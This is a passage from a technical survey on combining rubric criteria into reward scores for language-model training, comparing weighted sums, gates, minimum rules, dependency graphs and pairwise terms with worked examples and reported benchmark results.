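| Requirements | Gate | weighted sum if the answer meets the requirements, otherwise 0 | 6 weights and the thresholds |
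| Requirements | Minimum | lowest of x₁, …, xₙ | a common scale for all 6 |
| Criteria that presuppose others | Dependency graph | w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ, where q is a score reduced if a prerequisite fails | 6 weights and a number for each link |
| No stable pattern | Overall judgement | J(whole answer) | up to 64 separate values |

Each extra number to be estimated requires more data. Suppose a study collects 6,400 ratings, spread evenly over the 64 combinations, with a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is then about 0.6 points for a main effect, 1.25 for an interaction contrast and 2.5 for the value of a single combination.

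### Which rules fit the friendliness example

As before, a is 1 for an accurate answer and f is 1 for a friendly one. Let m be 1 if the tone suits the accuracy (friendly and accurate, or plain and inaccurate) and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Inaccurate, plain | Inaccurate, friendly | Accurate, plain | Accurate, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own values | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Best weighted sum: 3a − 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
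| Rescaled sum (one of two equally close fits) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gate on accuracy: a(2 + f) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum: the lower of 3a and 2 + f | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Graph that cuts credit for friendliness by 80% if the answer is inaccurate | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pairwise term: 2a − f + 2af | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum with a redefined feature: 3a + m − 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last two rules reproduce all four values, though an overall judgement would too if the judge shared this person's values. The gate, the minimum and the graph reproduce three but can't make friendliness count against an inaccurate answer. The monotone regression that Kitch and Shah used for peer reviews has the same limit.

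That one wrong value can change what a system learns. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain type of question correctly with probability p but can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so it has to use the same tone for all of them. To this person, friendliness is worth 2p − 1 on average, so a plain tone is better when p is below one half. Under the gate, friendliness is worth p on average, which is never negative, so training on the gate would make the chatbot friendly even on questions it usually gets wrong.

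### Free shapes and rescaled totals

The smallest change to a weighted sum is to give each feature its own curve. Fan and colleagues improved their writing model with a curve of this kind, which limits extreme scores. Converting each score to a probability helped less, with a result of 48.5 compared with 52.2 for the limits. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the gain comes from the shape of the curve. They set the limits separately for each group of answers to a prompt, by splitting the group's scores into a low and a high cluster and taking the median of each. One drawback is that an answer's reward then depends on the other answers in its group.

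A rescaled total suits removable interactions, such as the one in the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their logarithms add up, so F, the function that turns the sum back into a value, is the exponential. F makes no difference if the score is only used to pick the best of several answers, but it matters in training, which raises the average score. Suppose one chatbot always gives accurate plain answers, worth 3. Another gives accurate friendly answers half the time and inaccurate plain ones the other half, for an average of (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. On the logarithmic scale their averages are 1.10 and 0.90, so training on the sum of logarithms would favour the first chatbot, even though the second has the higher average value. Finding F takes ratings, repeated choices or choices between gambles, because it can't be worked out from rankings of single answers.

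### Pairwise terms and new features

If a few interactions recur in new data, the direct remedy is to add pairwise terms for them. These terms also make the score more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If a judge mistakes an inaccurate friendly answer for an accurate one, the pairwise formula gives it 3 instead of −1, a difference of 4 points. The same mistake changes the best weighted sum by only 3 points.

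Redefining a feature can make the product unnecessary. The sum 3a + m − 1 replaces "friendly" with the criterion "the tone suits the accuracy" (m), and its weights of 3 and 1 reproduce all four values. Anyone reading this rubric can see what it rewards, but a judge has to know whether an answer is accurate before scoring its tone.

Shi and Knox, following Ng and Russell, recommend putting any non-linearity into the features, which keeps the weights easy to read and to fit. Each question in their algorithm asks someone to compare two invented outcomes, x and y. If the person prefers x, the weighted sum of the features must be higher for x than for y, which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The algorithm chooses each question so that this plane passes through the centre of the weights that remain. The number of questions needed then grows no faster than n log κ, where n is the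 number of features and κ increases with n and with the precision required.

The method can't detect that a sum is the wrong form, because it defines each question only by the difference between the two outcomes' features. In the friendliness example, that difference is the same whether both answers are accurate or both are inaccurate, but the person's preferences are opposite in the two cases. Friendliness gets a positive or negative weight depending on which pair the algorithm constructs. The algorithm never repeats a difference, so the contradiction stays hidden. If the feature is instead "the tone suits the accuracy", the two differences have opposite signs and the person's answers are consistent. So researchers should test for interactions first, to settle the list of features, and then fit the weights.

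### Gates and minimum rules

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a gate for questions about images. Each question has its own rubric of essential and additional criteria, scored from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of all the scores, unless

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

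In either case the reward is zero, so an answer can partly miss one essential criterion but not two. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same question, so that small differences count for more. This can change which answers pass. Suppose the stretching also uses 0.5 as its threshold, and an answer scores 0.6 on the only essential criterion. If the group's scores run from 0.6 to 0.9, the 0.6 becomes 0.5 and the answer passes. If they run from 0.4 to 0.9, the 0.6 becomes 0.4 and the answer earns nothing.

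They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images and text, on three datasets. Compared with rewarding only answers that a program could verify, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. It is unknown how much of this gain is due to the gate, because the new reward also added the detailed criteria, the stretching and a specially trained judge. The ablations test the judge and the way it checks criteria, but no run replaces the gate with an ordinary weighted sum.

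*AdvancedIF* (2025) isolates the rule better. It trained models to follow instructions that contain several requirements, using three rewards based on the same rubrics:

| Reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 1 if the answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 58.1 |
| Average of the other two rewards | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria met | 53.6 |

The paper suggests that the all-or-nothing reward performed best because it matches how the benchmarks score answers. People who reject an answer for a single broken requirement would benefit from it for the same reason, but the result doesn't show how many people judge answers this way.

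A softer rule may work as well as a gate. *FACES* (2026) used four rules to rank 1,829 replies for an emotional-support chatbot. The top quarter under a weighted sum contained 11 critical failures, or 2.4 per cent. It contained none under a gate, the geometric mean or the Tchebycheff rule, which scores a reply by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal.

The geometric mean, (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), ranks options with positive scores in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. It is therefore additive after rescaling, but its part-worths are so steep near zero that other features can hardly make up for a very low score. In the budget example from the previous section, where people value an answer at the lower of its two scores, maximising the sum of logarithms gives (5, 2.5), which is worth 2.5. Maximising the sum of square roots gives an answer worth 1.67, and the best possible answer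 is worth 3.33.

Strictness also made little difference in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. With criteria rewritten into groups, appropriateness was 36.8 when each group was all-or-nothing, 36.3 when groups could earn partial credit and 36.9 when a single group held all the criteria. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

Another drawback of the single group was that, in about two-thirds of the sets of answers sampled in training, every answer received the same reward. A model trained by comparing answers within a set learns nothing from such a set. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) lists sparse rewards among the problems with reducing a rubric to a single score. For example, suppose an answer is rewarded only if it meets all ten criteria. If a model meets each criterion 80 per cent of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 11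 per cent of the time, and there is a 40 per cent chance that no answer in a set of eight is rewarded.

A sum can partly imitate a gate, which gives zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. If that criterion weighs more than all the optional ones together, an answer that fails it always scores lower than one that meets it. But if every sampled answer fails it, the sum still rewards those that meet optional criteria, which pushes training in an unhelpful direction. The gate gives them all zero, so training gets no direction from them.

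Where designers put the gate also matters. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, an agent that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score for the whole dimension. The reward is still a weighted average over dimensions, so high scores on the others can make up for the violation.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) gated individual reasoning steps and found no effect in training. Each step had scores for seven qualities. If logic and factuality both reached 0.5, the step earned the weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise, it earned the lower of its logic and factuality scores. This formula can lower a step's reward when its scores improve, which may have contributed to the null result. A step with 0.49 on logic and factuality and 0 on everything else earns 0.49. Raising both scores to 0.5 lowers its reward to at most 0.2, because no two qualities carry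 more than 40 per cent of the weight. The steps also had limited influence, since the total reward gave a weight of 3 to the outcome and 1 to the average step. The paper later applied the constraint when selecting an answer instead of in the reward.

Even a sound gate may not stop training from reinforcing failures. In *FACES*, a critical failure received the highest relative reward on 14.9 per cent of prompts under the sum, and still did on 11.1 per cent under the gate. This is probably because a failing reply can still be the best in a poor set.

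### Criteria that presuppose others

A medical rubric might give credit for citing evidence even when the diagnosis that the evidence supports is wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with this by having a language model link each criterion to its prerequisites. If a judge gives a criterion a score of p, its adjusted score is

q = p × (q′ + (1 − q′)λ),

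where q′ is the adjusted score of the prerequisite and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. With several prerequisites, p is multiplied by one such factor for each. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. They set it to 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer applies only if the answer gives medical advice. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

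Suppose a judge scores "cites evidence" at 0.9 and "correct diagnosis" at 0.1, and the diagnosis is a strong prerequisite for the evidence. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the diagnosis scores 0.9 instead, the adjusted score is 0.83.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule, keeping the data, criterion weights and training budget the same. The table gives average scores on benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, over three training runs:

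| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates at the same links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Prerequisites written into each criterion, then a weighted sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Graph with partial reductions | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The third row shows the result of writing the same prerequisites into the criteria and then adding as usual. This gained about 3.7 points on average, compared with 6.8 for the graph, so roughly half of the graph's gain came from telling the judge about the dependencies and the rest from the rule. The gain also depends on having the right links. On the medical benchmark, the full graph scored 62.9, the sum 56.7, and a graph with randomly rearranged links 55.8. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the graph-trained model in 73 per cent of the pairs that were not ties.

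Hard gates did worse than the sum here, although an all-or-nothing reward did best in *AdvancedIF*. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid partial credit when the judge is unreliable. The graph has a milder form of this problem. When the judge considered both a criterion and its prerequisite satisfied, the graph kept only 27 per cent of the criterion's credit on average, and hard gates kept 19 per cent. In a smaller set of cases labelled by people, the figures were 65 and 23 per cent.

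The graph also requires reliable links for every prompt. Two annotators checked 180 links and found 92 per cent valid, but did not count missing links. Because a failed prerequisite can only reduce a criterion's effect, a graph cannot reverse the effect of friendliness unless the designer adds a "friendly" criterion with a weight of −1 that applies only if the answer contains an error. With full suppression (λ = 0) at both links, the total becomes 2a + af − (1 − a)f, which equals the pairwise formula.

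### Leaving the combination to a judge

If interactions change from one kind of prompt to another without a clear pattern, a judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall score. In the medical experiments, this did as well as the rewritten groups, but in science it recovered at most about 3 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

A judge that gives an overall score provides no formula to inspect, and it may combine features differently from the people it stands in for. Researchers can check for this as they would with a reward model, by comparing the judge's interaction contrasts with people's.

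Another option is to let users choose the trade-off after training. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learned a separate reward model from each of several teachers in simulated control tasks. They then trained a set of systems, each with different weights on the teachers' rewards, for users to choose from. But every system still maximised a weighted sum, so users could not choose options where the trade-off frontier curves inward. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also stresses this limit.

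### Evidence that the rule makes little difference

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent gain from more elaborate aggregation. They kept the criteria and the judge's verdict on each one fixed, changed only how the verdicts were combined, and measured how often the total picked the better of two answers:

| Aggregation | DeepSeek judge | Llama judge |
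|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree of grouped criteria | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree with adjusted weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

If this comparison used all 1,500 of their cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.1 points. In another test, choosing criteria for clarity and how well they separated good answers from bad raised accuracy by 1.9 points. This supports their advice to work on the criteria before the formula.

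The comparison is narrow, though. A tree that takes a weighted average at each level is still a weighted sum of the original criteria, so the four methods probably differ only in their weights. Qian and colleagues did not test gates, minimum rules or pairwise terms. They also compared the methods only on existing answers, without training a system on each.

### Deciding whether to act on an interaction

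A developer who finds an interaction can decide what to do about it in four steps.

1. Estimate how much value people would lose if the system followed the sum. In the friendliness example, a sum with a small positive weight on friendliness makes every answer friendly. This costs 1 point for each inaccurate answer, or 0.1 points per answer if 90 per cent are accurate. Decide in advance how large a loss would justify a more complicated rule. If the confidence interval for the loss includes that limit, collect more data.

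2. Check that the interaction is stable across people and prompts, using a model that gives each person their own contrast. If the contrasts are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 98 per cent of people have a positive contrast, and one pairwise term suits nearly everyone. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the contrast is negative for 40 per cent of people. Personal models are then a better choice, if there are enough data to fit them.

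3. Find out whether training will reach the affected combinations. Sampling many answers from the current system and looking at those with the highest sums is a cheap first check, but it can't reveal answers that the system does not yet produce. A short training run on the sum can. Then repeat the first step with the new mix of answers. If the run lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, for example, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4 points per answer.

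4. If the loss is still above the limit, train two systems that differ only in the aggregation rule. Ask people who did not supply the original ratings to compare the two systems' answers, and keep the sum unless they prefer the answers from the new rule.
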